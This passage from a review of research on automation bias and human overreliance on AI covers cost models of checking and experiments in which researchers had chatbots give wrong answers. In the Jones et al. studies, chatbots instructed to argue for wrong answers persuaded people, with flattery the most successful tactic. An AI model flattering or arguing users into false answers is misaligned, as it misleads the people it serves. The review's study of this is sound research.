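In the original version of the model, with free corrections and no false alarms, checking pays when p is above c/(d × L), or 3.75%. Suppose the program improves and errs 3% of the time instead of 5%, with the rule still on the screen. A check would now save $2.40 on average, less than the $3 it costs, so Dina rightly stops checking. Her average cost per shipment falls from $4 ($3 for the check and $1 for missed errors) to $3, even though the number of wrong codes that get past her rises from 10 to 30 per 1,000 shipments. Without checks, the program's error rate would have to fall below 1% for fewer wrong codes to get through than before the improvement.

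The value of checking also varies between shipments. If the program errs once in 1,000 times, checking an ordinary shipment saves an average of 8 cents, far less than the $3 the check costs. But if a wrong code on a load of chemicals would cost $10,000, checking that load saves an average of $8. A sensible user of a very reliable machine therefore checks the cases where an error would be expensive. Someone used to accepting every answer will fail to check these cases too.

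The incentive to check also depends on who bears the loss from a mistake. If the importer pays the fines, Dina's own L may be close to zero, and she has no selfish reason to check. In the Reno arrest, the false match mostly harmed Killinger, not the officer who had to decide whether to look further.

Dina's check is all or nothing, but people can usually decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error that is there. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if caught and 600 minutes if it gets through. Another minute of checking is worthwhile while the chance of a remaining error is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The worker stops at this threshold whether the machine errs 30% or 3% of the time, so errors get through at the same rate. A better machine shortens the work without making it more accurate, until its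 error rate falls below 0.85% and the worker stops checking altogether. This exact result depends on an assumption about how the chance of finding an error declines as the search goes on. Under other assumptions, the rate of missed errors changes as the machine improves.

A worker has to know the machine's error rate to decide whether checking is worthwhile, and learning that rate takes a lot of work. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 audited drafts without a single error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. Underestimating the rate does more harm than overestimating it. In the model, a worker who believes the machine is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once the time later lost to missed errors is included. A worker who is too suspicious by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction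 on an AI reviewer, which let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, and in none when told their true reliability. The result is weak evidence about people, who aren't told in a prompt how much they would lose by checking or by missing an error.

### Rational deference and miserliness

Rational deference is accepting an answer unchecked because a check would cost more than it is expected to save. Dina defers rationally once the rule has disappeared from her screen. If she had accepted everything while the rule was still there, she would have been a miser, skipping checks worth $4 to save $3. In both cases she accepts 100% of the codes, including every wrong one, so we can't tell rational deference from miserliness by her acceptance rate or her overreliance.

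Fok and Weld propose separate terms for the two ways of judging such behavior. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the machine was right in each case, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the person's policy was good given what they could know. Automation bias is graded by strategy, unlike overreliance, which is graded by outcome, so Dina shows automation bias only when she skips checks that would have been worth the effort.

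The distinction is easy to apply to Dina because her costs are given. With real people, c includes the unpleasantness of thinking, which researchers can't measure with a clock. Someone who skips a check worth $4 might say that the effort feels like $5 to them. If researchers always accept that answer, they will count every miser as rational. They can avoid this by pricing the effort separately, for example by offering Dina $3.50 to do an equally tiring check in another task. If she takes the money but still skips checks worth $4 in her own work, the effort was not too costly for her, and she was accepting the machine's answers by default, as the miser account predicts.

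Another approach is to compare people's behavior with the best possible strategy for a task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone could not justify watching it less. Applying the model to data from earlier experiments showed that participants with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently.

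### Whether people respond to the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice. They propose that people weigh, consciously or not, the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task, by doing it alone or checking the machine's answer, against those of simply relying on the machine. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was generally right 80% of the time.

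When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they followed more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as expected if people check less when checking is harder. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. It made no clear difference in the small mazes, as predicted, or in the medium ones, where Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help. They suggest that the medium mazes were not hard enough, which is plausible but was not their prediction.

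Other participants received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. They overrelied about as much as people who got no explanation. When the program instead colored the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition followed a wrong suggestion. Apparently, an explanation has to make errors easier to find if it is to reduce overreliance much.

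Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. If the AI errs one time in five, a perfect check is worth an average of 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower. But many participants in the first three studies caught errors even though they earned no bonus. They must have cared about being right or enjoyed the mazes, as some said they did. The benefit of checking is therefore hard to estimate, and it may be quite different in a dull job with serious consequences.

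Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighting than for written directions. Testing the miser account requires this kind of separate measure of how people value effort. The evidence on personality was weaker. People's need for cognition did not affect their response to explanations in the largest mazes as predicted, though an exploratory analysis found some sign of the effect in medium mazes.

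The mazes are a favorable case for the cost account, because a wrong path was always visibly wrong. Few explanations outside the laboratory reveal errors so reliably. Still, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), who used AI for their own purposes, similarly reported adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. These are self-reports, and participants may have described habits as decisions.

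Whether people check a machine's answer may also depend on whether their peers do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a network of users who are influenced by how much their peers verify. Making verification easier was not enough on its own to prevent widespread overreliance, because users were still influenced by peers who didn't verify. Making verification visible to others helped. A simulation can't establish that offices work this way, but it suggests why making checks easier might not change a group's behavior, even if each member dislikes effort.

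### Explanations that tell people when to think

An explanation can also help people decide whether to investigate an answer at all. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt study this with a model of rational inattention, the theory that people choose how much attention to give something based on the effort it takes. The paper builds on their 2024 article *Human and Machine*, which dealt with machine advice to people with limited attention.

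In the model, a machine is either always right or no better than a coin toss, and the user doesn't know which. The explanation is a clue to the machine's quality. Explainability is the probability that the clue is correct, from 50%, which is worthless, to 100%. After seeing the machine's prediction and the clue, the user can investigate further at a price, λ, for each unit of uncertainty removed. The proofs, which Boyacı and colleagues give in an *Electronic Companion*, imply that the user stops investigating once their confidence in an answer reaches

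e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

If a right answer is worth 1, this threshold is 88% when λ is 0.5 and 73% when λ is 1, so people who find thinking more effortful settle for less certainty.

A weak clue never makes the user confident enough to decide without investigating. The user still investigates until equally confident, so reliance doesn't change, but the investigation takes less effort. A stronger clue can convince the user to follow the machine without further thought. Such clues are usually correct, so overreliance falls. Underreliance rises because a right answer sometimes comes with an unconvincing explanation, which makes the user more likely to reject it, but accuracy improves on balance.

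The model implies that removing a good explanation makes users accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones. Both changes raise the acceptance rate, as in the version of Dina's case with false alarms, but for a different reason. Dina accepts more because she has given up checking, whereas these users investigate every unexplained prediction but are worse at telling when to trust it. The model also implies that better explanations can add to a user's mental burden when the user is short of time, has a complex task and doubts the machine. Boyacı and colleagues derive all of this mathematically, and it remains to be seen whether people behave this way.

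### Misjudging the effort saved

Even someone who weighs effort against benefits will choose badly if they misjudge the effort. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared what people expect from AI with what they get in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. The 24 tasks were simple, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake in a sentence.

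One group predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without the chatbot, it saved 7.5 seconds, and the overall difference in time was not statistically significant. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt. People predicted their unaided times quite accurately but underestimated how long the work would take with AI.

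In another of the studies, people who were free to choose used the chatbot on 47% of tasks, more than the 33% a separate group had predicted for themselves. Using it also seemed to make people more likely to use it again. People who had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone.

Yu and colleagues call much of this use inefficient, but the results for effort are mixed. Under random assignment, people with the chatbot reported 0.62 points less mental effort on a seven-point scale, compared with an expected reduction of 0.90. A cognitive miser might be satisfied with that reduction even if the chatbot saved no time. Among people who chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The studies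 also compare the averages of different groups, so they cannot show that any particular person misjudged their own savings.

The experiment was about using AI rather than checking it, but one result may also apply to checking. People overestimated how much effort the tasks would take without help, predicting 2.66 on the scale and reporting 2.36 afterwards. Checking an opaque machine often means redoing the task. If people overestimate that effort too, some will skip worthwhile checks and believe they are deferring rationally. Dina would do this if she thought a $3 check cost $4.50. Trying a few checks and seeing how long they take might correct her estimate, but it would not help someone who already knows how much effort checking takes and dislikes it.

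### What would count for and against the claim about opacity

If opacity raises acceptance by making answers harder to check, people should check less when they can't see the machine's reasoning, and this should explain most of the increase in acceptance. Researchers therefore need to measure checking directly, for example by recording whether people open the source documents and how long they spend on them. If acceptance rises while people check as much as before, opacity may be making their checks less effective or making the machine seem more authoritative, but it isn't discouraging them from checking.

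The claim predicts that Dina would go back to checking if her program hid its reasoning but linked each code to an official ruling on the same product. If people with such an easy check still accepted more answers from a machine that hid its reasoning than from one that showed it, that would count against the claim. The claim also predicts that showing the reasoning will change little if it doesn't make errors easier to find, and the results for written directions in the maze studies fit this prediction.

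Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of an AI agent's work to spell out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the redesign had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Easier checks should also have led people to catch more errors, but participants may have used the time they saved to finish sooner instead of looking further.

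Varying the stakes tests the claim more exactly. With Dina's original numbers, checking is worthwhile when an error costs more than $75 if the rule is visible and more than $120 if it is hidden. Hiding the rule should make her stop checking only between those amounts. Below $75 she wouldn't check either way. Above $120 she would check either way, and hiding the rule would raise acceptance only from 96% to 97.5%. An experiment at a single level of stakes could easily miss this range, so finding no effect there would be weak evidence against the claim. A large effect of the same size at every level would be much stronger evidence against it, because people would then be responding to opacity regardless of what checking was worth.

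When people can't follow a machine's answers, those who already think the machine is reliable should become more likely to accept them, and those who don't should become less likely to, provided they have another way to do the task. If people who trusted the machine instead became less willing to accept its answers, even though checking had become harder, the effort of checking could not explain their decisions.

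## Experiments in which the machine gives wrong advice

To find out when people follow a machine's wrong advice, researchers deliberately build machines that make mistakes. The design comes from the cockpit-simulator research mentioned earlier, in which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students fly a simple simulated mission, some with a computer aid and some with only their gauges. The aid failed to announce a few events and gave a few wrong directives. Students with the aid followed most of the wrong directives and missed events that students without it caught.

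Because the researchers had planted the errors, they knew where each one was and what evidence against it the students could see. Later experiments use the same design but replace the cockpit with company reports, logic puzzles, film trivia or tissue images. Most study only commission errors.

### When rejecting advice takes more work

If people are cognitive misers, they should let more wrong suggestions through when rejecting one takes extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for a particular year and type of emission, and the workers decided whether it was correct. The figures were attributed to an AI, but the researchers wrote them, modeling the errors on mistakes that language models had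 made with such tables.

Half of the workers could reject a figure with one click. The other half also had to find the right figure and type it in. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure. As predicted, workers who had to type corrections rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. But they rejected fewer correct figures too, and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' age, sex, attitudes and other characteristics, those who had to type corrections still made fewer of them, but the difference in accuracy disappeared.

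Beck and colleagues write in their abstract that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In the results they call this tendency weak, which fits the figures better. It is also unclear whether the workers became less engaged. The experiment varied the work of correcting an error, not of finding one. In the customs example, this would be like keeping the price of Dina's check at $3 and charging her extra for every code she rejects. Some workers may have spotted an error and let it pass to avoid the typing, which would be miserly. Others may have gone back to the table to look for the right figure and discovered that the AI's was correct. That would explain why they rejected fewer correct figures, and it would mean the extra work made them check more carefully.

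Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on tables they judged correctly and on tables they got wrong, so these times do not suggest that they made less effort on the tables where they missed errors. However, in the adjusted analysis, workers who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The type of error mattered much more than the typing requirement. Workers caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying the accounting rules. The rules were on the screen throughout, but applying them took some understanding of how companies report emissions. Most of these failures look like what Stanovich calls missing mindware, meaning that the workers lacked the knowledge to spot the error, however hard they tried.

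Two other variations had no clear effect. Some workers could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve their accuracy. The bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to a worker with an average chance of winning, so it was a weak test of motivation. Beck and colleagues also made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, expecting an early impression to last, but this did not influence how people judged the remaining seven. Workers apparently received no feedback during the task, so only those who had caught the early errors had any reason to become suspicious.

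The best predictor of performance was a worker's attitude to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. Those who viewed AI less favorably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, so something else about the skeptics might explain their accuracy. Still, it suggests that trust in AI may explain missed errors at least as well as lack of effort does. Because every worker saw suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made on their own.

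### A chatbot that gives the tempting answer

In Shaw and Nave's first study, 359 people in a laboratory tried to solve seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale in both cases.

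People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

People followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time when they consulted it, but they consulted it on only 52.8% of the problems for which it had a wrong answer. They therefore followed wrong advice on 42% of those problems (0.528 × 0.798). Many would also have given the tempting answer unaided. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, compared with 31.5% for people whose chatbot was wrong, a difference of about 14 percentage points. On balance, roughly one in three cases of following wrong advice turned what would have been a right answer into a wrong one.

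The table shows the percentage of problems people solved in this study and in a later one, in which some participants earned money for right answers and received feedback. The last column averages over problems with right and wrong advice.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss from wrong advice | Average with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 14.3 | about 51 |
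| Later study, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 11.7 | 49.6 |
| Later study, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 18.7 | 63.3 |

In the first study, a chatbot that was wrong half the time left people slightly better off than no chatbot. Its right answers often replaced a mistake, while many of its wrong answers replaced another wrong answer. If people reacted in the same way to a chatbot with a different accuracy, q, they would do better with it than without it whenever

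71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) > 45.8

which is true when q is above about 36%. People would probably not react in exactly the same way, but the calculation shows how much the damage from wrong advice depends on how well people do without it.

Accepting the wrong answers still isn't sensible, because problems of this kind are usually quick to check. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not clearly fall as they received more wrong answers.

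In a second study, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem, expecting them to rely more on the chatbot, as a cognitive miser might. But participants under time pressure consulted it on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit, and when it was wrong they followed it about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). This is weak evidence against the prediction, because typing a question and reading the reply also takes time, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Time pressure did lower accuracy, from 46.9% to 32.6% on problems without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on problems with it.

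In the third study, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the rest. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

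Yet the table shows that wrong advice hurt this group's performance no less than it hurt people without pay and feedback. Pay and feedback raised unaided performance by about 22 points but performance with wrong advice by only about 15. The loss from wrong advice therefore looks larger with pay and feedback, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance, and the unaided figures come from one problem per person. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were solving more problems themselves. The study also can't show whether pay or feedback helped, because no one received only one of them.

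The results for need for cognition only partly fit the miser account. In the first study, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and solved more of the problems on which it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its advice, though the estimate was in the expected direction and too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect. In the second study, the link between need for cognition and use of the chatbot was weaker and not statistically significant. Enjoying effortful thinking may make people more likely to start on a problem themselves but not more likely to check an answer they have asked for.

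In both studies, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed its advice more. In the first study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, where the analysis combined right and wrong advice, intelligence made no clear difference to how often people followed the advice.

The chatbot always gave a rationale, so these studies do not show whether opacity would have made people accept more or fewer of its answers.

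### Giving up an answer one already has

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied people who had already worked out an answer and so would save no effort by switching to the machine's.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In most of the experiments the adviser was a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. To establish a track record, a "helpful" chatbot argued for the right answer on each of the first four questions, while an "unhelpful" one argued for the wrong answer on each. Both kinds agreed with the participant's original answer on two of these questions and disagreed on the other two.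 On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed.

The third of their four experiments, with 420 students, is the most revealing. The fifth and last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Every chatbot therefore argued for a wrong answer on that question, whatever its record. Some participants had a conversation with the chatbot, while others saw only one sentence giving its answer. Some found out after each question whether they had been right. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

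| What happened on the first four questions | After a conversation | After one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right, participant got feedback | 67% | 25% |
| Chatbot wrong, participant got feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Chatbot right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Chatbot wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

In the two rows without feedback, the chatbot's record made no reliable difference. The gap in conversation, where the unhelpful chatbot seems more persuasive, could easily have arisen by chance.

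Participants who received feedback learned to distrust the unhelpful chatbot and rely on the helpful one. This made them more vulnerable to the helpful chatbot's first mistake, which misled 67% of them, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Following it was arguably reasonable, because they had seen the chatbot get all four earlier questions right, including two on which they had confidently disagreed with it. Like the doctor who follows a program that is right 99 times in 100, they overrelied without clearly showing automation bias. The 21% who followed a chatbot they had seen fail four times had much less justification, though Jones and colleagues could not rule out that random answer changes explained this figure.

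Saving effort does not easily explain these switches, because participants already had the right answer and were nearly certain of it. Judging by their stated confidence, only about 3% should have switched by chance. Yet 16% to 19% of those without feedback abandoned the right answer after reading one sentence that offered no reasons. They must have given the machine some authority, or been less sure than they claimed.

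Across all conditions, 42% of people switched after a conversation, compared with 17% after one sentence. If people mainly wanted to avoid thinking, the single sentence should have worked at least as well, since it took less effort to read. Answers that came with arguments misled more people than answers without any, the opposite of what the claim about opacity suggests. But a conversation is also longer than an unexplained answer, responds to the person's objections, and gives the chatbot a chance to flatter them, which was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

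Conversation also helped people recognize good advice. On the first four questions, among people without feedback, the chatbot persuaded those who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it gave only a bare answer in a single sentence, the figures were 25% and 32%. Arguing therefore raised the success rate of right advice by 56 percentage points and that of wrong advice by 16. The comparison is exploratory, and the right and wrong advice came from chatbots with different track records. But it suggests that people weigh what they hear, at least on questions where they have firm views.

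When people knew less about a question, they rarely resisted wrong advice. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which the participant had little confidence. Without feedback, 90% of those with a helpful chatbot switched to its answer, as did 89% of those with an unhelpful one, so the chatbot was no more persuasive when it was right. Up to 40% might have switched by chance because they were so unsure. Participants later estimated that the helpful chatbot had made fewer errors than the unhelpful one, so some may have noticed the difference without acting on it.

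The fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. On the first question, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while the human advisers persuaded 50%. Participants weren't told what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the chatbot recognized it as an AI. The experiment can't separate the effect of a machine's authority from that of the quality of its arguments, since the chatbot's messages were typically about four times as long as the humans'. On the fifth question, people with a human adviser switched 65% of the time when the adviser was right and 33% when the adviser was wrong. People with the chatbot switched 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Defending a false claim may be harder for human advisers than for the chatbot, but the gap between right and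 wrong advice did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two.

Jones and colleagues report that people with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. That fits the miser account, but it does not show that effort was the reason. People who enjoy thinking may also have better grounds for their original answers, which would make them harder to persuade.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

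People who don't know an answer can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and its answers were almost always wrong.

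In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right. Across the three later experiments, when people were not paid for accuracy, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it.

Unlike in Shaw and Nave's problems, the wrong answers here were not the ones people would typically have given anyway. Wrong advice that replaces a blank or another mistake doesn't change the number of right answers, so the 18-point drop, about two-thirds of the right answers, must come from people who would otherwise have been right. People were also far more confident with the AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, when people were not paid for accuracy, their average rating was 30 out of 100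 without the AI and 76 with it.

In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. Under these rules, a person should answer only when they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the third of these designs, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people who stood to lose money declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for people without AI.

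Access to the AI was costly in the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question. Those without AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, which would lose them an average of half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, which would lose them 6 cents per question. Over six questions, access to the AI cost them about 33 cents, in a study with a base payment of £0.30.

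Payment did change how people used the AI. When money was at stake, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 otherwise, and they got more questions right. If everyone had believed that the AI was the best available source, the chance of losing money should not have made them consult it less. Some participants probably doubted the AI but used it anyway when no money was at stake, as a cognitive miser would. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on how often people declined to answer when AI was available, but they found no such interaction in any of the three experiments.

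They argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, following it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether it was sensible depends on what participants could know, not on how the advice turned out. Participants were not warned that the questions were chosen to make the AI fail. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5 and other recent models, all of them got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the rest. Someone used to such models had good reason to expect a right answer, and little except their memory of the film to check it against. The experiments show that people will rely on a machine when they cannot tell that it is wrong, but the participants were not necessarily lazy or unreasonable to do so.

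A person who remembers the uniform's color and still accepts the wrong one is harder to excuse. People who received the AI's wrong advice gave fewer right answers than the group without AI, so this must have happened fairly often, unless many of that group's right answers were lucky guesses.

### Whether training protects people

Most of these participants were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. The pathologists in the first section had such knowledge but still switched from a correct assessment to a wrong one about 7% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates between 6% and 11%.

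The pathologists' 7% is a share of all aided assessments, so it can't be compared directly with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first study, which is a share of only the cases in which the chatbot was wrong and the person had chosen to consult it. A hospital could have a low rate among all assessments simply because its software is seldom wrong.

Time pressure did not make the pathologists switch to wrong predictions more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. They relied more on the network when they had less time. A cognitive miser would do this, but so would a sensible person who had not had time to form a good estimate. Pathologists relied on the network less if they had more professional experience or had been more confident when working alone, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

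Ben's rejections in the first section showed that a person can rely less on a machine without relying on it better. The same distinction matters for a study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. If the computer was usually right, revising may have helped their patients.

Studies that measure the effect of wrong advice separately show that it can mislead even people with medical training. A meta-analysis of clinical experiments, which Rosbach and colleagues also cite, found that wrong advice from a decision aid increased the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%. The experiments covered tasks such as interpreting electrocardiograms and giving drugs. Most of this research predates language models, whose fluent arguments may be harder to resist than older software's alerts and suggestions.

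Military training may have a more general benefit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants had to identify a military target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, so the experiment could measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

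Kahn and colleagues found that cadets were less prone to distorted judgment than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The researchers had reasons to expect either this result or the opposite. Cadets learn about AI and its responsible use, and they know that lives may depend on their choices. But officers might defer to machines because modern combat demands fast decisions and few officers understand AI technically.

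It is much less certain that training caused the difference. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the academy selects its students. Kahn and colleagues chose members of the public who resembled the cadets in age and education, but these people came from several countries and had taken an earlier survey. The cadets, who took the survey in May 2025, may simply have had more experience with AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and those who did received a few bonus points for their course. Kahn and colleagues say they can't definitively prove that training had an effect. Cadets in a classroom also have more time and less fear than officers in combat.

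Expertise probably protects people mainly by helping them see that advice is wrong. This would explain why the workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most garbled numbers but missed most errors that required knowledge of the accounting rules, and why the students in Jones and colleagues' study were easier to persuade when they were unsure. If so, the protection is narrow. A pathologist's training should help with a misread tissue image, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a customs code. Even within their own field, experts have little protection when a case is as hard for them as the film questions were for everyone else.

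### What planted errors leave out

Experimenters plant errors because real ones are too rare to study efficiently. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, 2,784 workers each judged seven figures that counted. Four of the seven were wrong, which gave 11,136 encounters with an error. If only 1% of the figures had been wrong, the same workers would have met about 195. The error rates in these experiments are therefore far above those of most machines people use at work. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time when people consulted it, and Marcoccia and colleagues' AI was nearly always wrong.

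Frequent machine errors can distort an experiment's results in either direction. Participants expect the machine to be right because most machines they have used were, and a short experiment without feedback gives them little chance to revise that expectation. They may then look more gullible than they would be with a machine they knew. But people who notice several errors in ten minutes become more alert than someone who reviews mostly correct output for months. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently highly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If so, experiments with frequent errors underestimate automation bias with reliable machines, and the 1999 simulator experiment, in which the aid was right 94% of the time, is more realistic in this respect than later ones.

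The choice of errors also affects the results. Shaw and Nave planted answers that people find tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that people could hardly check. Real machines also make mistakes that anyone would notice and mistakes that only a specialist would. A rate of overreliance from one of these experiments describes how people respond to a particular set of errors. Applying it to a hospital or a bank requires knowing what kinds of mistakes the machine there makes.

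Low stakes make the miser account especially hard to test. Leaving aside the lottery, Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents for a right answer, so even a perfect check on a chatbot that is wrong half the time was worth only 10 cents on average. An online worker earning $12 an hour makes that in 30 seconds. Participants who skipped a longer check may have been using their time reasonably, and those who received no bonus had no financial reason to check. A doctor or police officer has much stronger reasons to check, but may also have a long queue of cases, a supervisor who wants quick decisions, and the option of blaming the software.

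These experiments also don't vary the effort of finding out whether the machine is right, which is what the miser account is about. Beck and colleagues changed the effort of correcting the machine, Shaw and Nave changed the time available and the reward, and Marcoccia and colleagues made checking nearly impossible for everyone. People in all of these experiments followed wrong advice often enough to do harm, but trust in the machine, lack of knowledge and the persuasiveness of the machine's arguments explain much of this at least as well as a reluctance to think.

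## Experiments that vary how much of the machine's reasoning people see

If opacity makes people accept more recommendations, showing them the machine's reasoning should lower acceptance. Researchers test this by giving several groups the same recommendations with different amounts of information about how the machine produced them. This information may be a description of the model, an explanation of each recommendation, or text in which a language model works toward its answer. Showing more of it has lowered acceptance in some cases and raised it in others, sometimes within a single experiment.

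### Showing how the model works

Showing people how an algorithm works can make them reject more of its good advice. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) asked 450 students in an operations management class whether they wanted to know how a machine reaches its advice, and 95% said yes. The students then chose which spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm. It ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and picked from the top until it reached the limit. Students who learned this followed the advice less often than students who saw only the answer, even though the advice was optimal for all 15 sets of parts.

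Haubitz and colleagues suspected that the students had expected something more sophisticated. In their laboratory experiment, participants forecast demand for ten products, looked at an algorithm's forecasts and then revised their own. Everyone saw the same algorithm forecasts, but some participants learned nothing about the method behind them, some read about a simple method, and some read about a complex one. Compared with unexplained advice, people gave less weight to advice from the simple method and more to advice from the complex one. The journal version, *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), reports a set of such experiments and describes the pattern as a plateau, meaning that an algorithm loses influence when people think it is too simple for the task, but not when they think it is too complex.

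These experiments kept the advice the same and changed only the description of the method behind it. For simple methods, the results support the claim that people accept more when they can't see how a machine works. But the effort of checking doesn't explain the results well, because describing a complex method increased the weight people gave to the advice, even though the description gave them little to check with. They seem to have judged the forecasts partly by how impressive the method sounded. That is a bad guide, because when demand varies around a constant level, as it did in the experiment, a plain average of past sales is hard to beat.

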